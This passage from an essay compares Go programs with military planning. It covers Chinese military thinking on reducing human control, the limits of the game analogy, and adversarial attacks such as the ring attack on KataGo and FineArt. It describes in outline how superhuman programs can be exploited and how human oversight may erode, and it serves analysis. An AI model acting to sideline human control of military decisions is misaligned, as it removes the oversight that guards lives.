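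The "singularity" in the title is a future point at which fighting moves too fast for people to follow. Kania explains in Lawfare, a website on national-security law, that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army expect humans "in the loop" to become a liability at that point, so programs would take on more of the work of command. Kania does not endorse the idea and says the questions it raises about human control cannot be answered yet.

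The idea has since become part of a larger doctrine. Kania (2021) reports that Chinese military leaders expect artificial intelligence to matter as much in future wars as information technology does now. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), published by the American research organisation CNA, surveys 52 articles from Communist Party-affiliated outlets between 2017 and 2020 and describes a similar vision of a battlefield dominated by machines.

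AlphaGo also had a political effect. An essay from the Hoover Institution attributes China's strong state support for artificial intelligence partly to worry that the West was ahead, as AlphaGo's mastery of Go had shown. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. A government could reasonably conclude from the match that it was behind in AI, even if Go programs offer no lessons for war.

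The case for comparing a military campaign to a game of Go is better than it may look. Both are long series of choices against an opponent who answers each one, and the value of an early choice may show only much later. Commanders have always had to act on judgements they could not fully explain. If an opponent's machines decide in seconds, a staff that insists on understanding every recommendation may be too late to use it. Programs can also be strong when information is hidden. Wang and colleagues point out that programs have beaten professionals at poker, and that other methods have scaled up to Stratego, a board game in which each side conceals the identity of its pieces and whose tree of possible games is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's.

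Those are still games, with rules and a score. Two centuries ago the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz compared war to a game of cards, because so much of it turns on chance and on what the other side is hiding. Poker programs have weakened the part of the objection that concerns hidden cards, but the other differences remain:

| | Chess or Go | A military plan |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed | Both sides bring new weapons and tactics |
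| Information | The whole board | Each side hides its forces and intentions |
| Result | Win, loss or draw | People disagree about what counts as success |
| Replays | As many as a player likes | None, only exercises and simulations |
| Who can test the program | Anyone | A few people with clearance |
| Cost of a bad experiment | One game | Lives |
| Rivals | Thousands of games a year | Few wars, each with many causes |

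Suppose a program recommends sending a brigade somewhere the staff can see no use for it, and estimates a 60 per cent chance of success, against 50 per cent for the staff's own plan. A Go player testing whether a new opening really wins 60 per cent of the time would need about 200 games to have an 80 per cent chance of telling that rate from 50 per cent. The commander will see only one outcome, and even if the program's plan succeeds, nobody can find out whether the staff's plan would have succeeded too.

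Armies can also train a program in simulations, which have rules and a score and can be replayed any number of times. A program could become superhuman inside a simulation, but its record there would be evidence about war only as far as the simulation's assumptions are right. People have to write those assumptions, including how quickly a frightened unit breaks and whether an ally joins in. They must also decide on the score. In Go a half-point win counts in full, so AlphaGo could ignore the margin. A general has to choose between taking a city in a week with heavy losses and taking it in two months with lighter ones, and officers who agree on every fact may still disagree about which is better.

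The attack on KataGo is more relevant to military programs than AlphaGo's win is. An enemy would look for positions that a program misjudges, which the professionals who use KataGo had no reason to do. Secrecy would give a military program some protection, but the ring attack also worked on FineArt, and Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop an attack on an open program and use it against a closed one. They discuss automated driving and financial trading, not armies. Tseng and colleagues reason that if a superhuman program is so vulnerable in a game as orderly as Go, programs with open-ended uses will probably be harder to protect.

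A military program might be harder to exploit than KataGo. Wang and colleagues' attacker practised against a copy of KataGo that never changed, but an enemy might not have a copy. An army could also retrain its program between battles, or have officers overrule recommendations that looked wrong. However, KataGo's developers did retrain it, and it lost to the next attacker. Officers could overrule a bad recommendation only if they recognised it. A human who knew the ring pattern could easily spot KataGo's mistakes. An officer told to put a brigade in an unexpected place might not know whether the recommendation was a mistake or a strong move that only looked like one, as AlphaGo's move 37 did.

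The comparison holds best for narrow military tasks that resemble games. Crews who intercept missiles can fire at targets on a test range many times and see at once whether they hit, and planners who schedule cargo flights can compare a program's timetable with their own every week. In such tasks an army can build a record of results much as Go players did. It would still need people to attack the system, as Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, because a target on a test range doesn't look for weaknesses in the program tracking it.
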